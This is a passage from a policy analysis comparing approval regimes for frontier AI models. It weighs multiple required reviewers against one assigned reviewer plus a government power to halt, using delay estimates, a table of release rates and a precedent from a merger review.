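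### Why not require many approvals?

If several reviewers must all approve, the developer can't choose among them, so nobody needs to assign a reviewer. The most obvious drawback is delay. Suppose a review is equally likely to take any time from 4 to 12 weeks, or eight weeks on average. If four reviewers work at once, the slowest takes an average of 10.4 weeks. If they work in turn, all four take an average of 32 weeks. Simultaneous review is faster but requires four teams to have access to the model at the same time.

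There may not be four good review teams. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If six developers each needed two full assessments a year, using one reviewer for each would mean 12 reviews, and using four would mean 48. Reviewers might meet that demand by doing shallower work or copying one another's tests, and the extra approvals would then mostly repeat the same errors.

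Veto holders can also use their vetoes for purposes unrelated to safety. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch rival. Eight of the nine required jurisdictions had approved the deal, but China had not by the companies' deadline. Many observers blamed the US-China trade dispute, although China's government denied a connection. AI reviewers with vetoes could likewise withhold approval to gain access, money or a change in an unrelated policy. A competitor or foreign government with a veto would have an even stronger reason to do so.

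A law can limit this by tying each veto to one danger and requiring written reasons. For instance, a biosecurity agency could block a model for the help it gives with pathogens but not for political opinions in its output. Deadlines also help, but the law then has to specify what happens if a reviewer misses one. In American merger control, companies can usually go ahead if the authorities do not act within the waiting period, while drug companies cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. When reviewers are overloaded, the merger rule leads to false approvals and the drug rule to false refusals.

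### One reviewer and a power to halt

Under a mixed design, a developer could proceed only if one assigned reviewer approved and the government did not exercise a separate power to halt. To compare this with other designs, suppose an ordinary reviewer approves 10% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, while a lenient one approves 30% and 90%. Suppose also that the government, using its own information, stops half of the dangerous models that a reviewer has approved, but only 2% of the safe ones.

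| Design | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One assigned reviewer | 10% | 80% |
| One assigned reviewer, plus a government halt | 5% | 78.4% |
| Lenient reviewer chosen by the developer, plus a government halt | 15% | 88.2% |
| Two independent reviewers, both required | 1% | 64% |

If 1% of models are dangerous, a false approval must be more than about 356 times as bad as a false refusal for requiring two reviewers to be better than having one reviewer and a government power to halt models. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. For most other models, one reviewer and a power to halt would block far fewer safe releases. This comparison assumes that the government rarely halts a safe model. That is more plausible if the government must meet a high legal standard and defend its order in court, as it would under FRONTIER.

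The government also has to find out about the danger in time. If it acts only on reviewers' warnings, it will stop none of the dangerous models that reviewers mistakenly approve, and the second row of the table will be identical to the first. The FDIC had this problem at Washington Mutual, where it depended on another agency for access. To use a power to halt AI models, the government therefore needs its own tests, incident reports or staff inside the companies. FRONTIER would supply incident reports and let the government demand further assessments, while SAFE would supply the staff.

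A halt after release is also much less effective once a model's weights have been published. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A law could therefore require one approval for hosted models, with the option of a later halt, and a second independent approval before a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.
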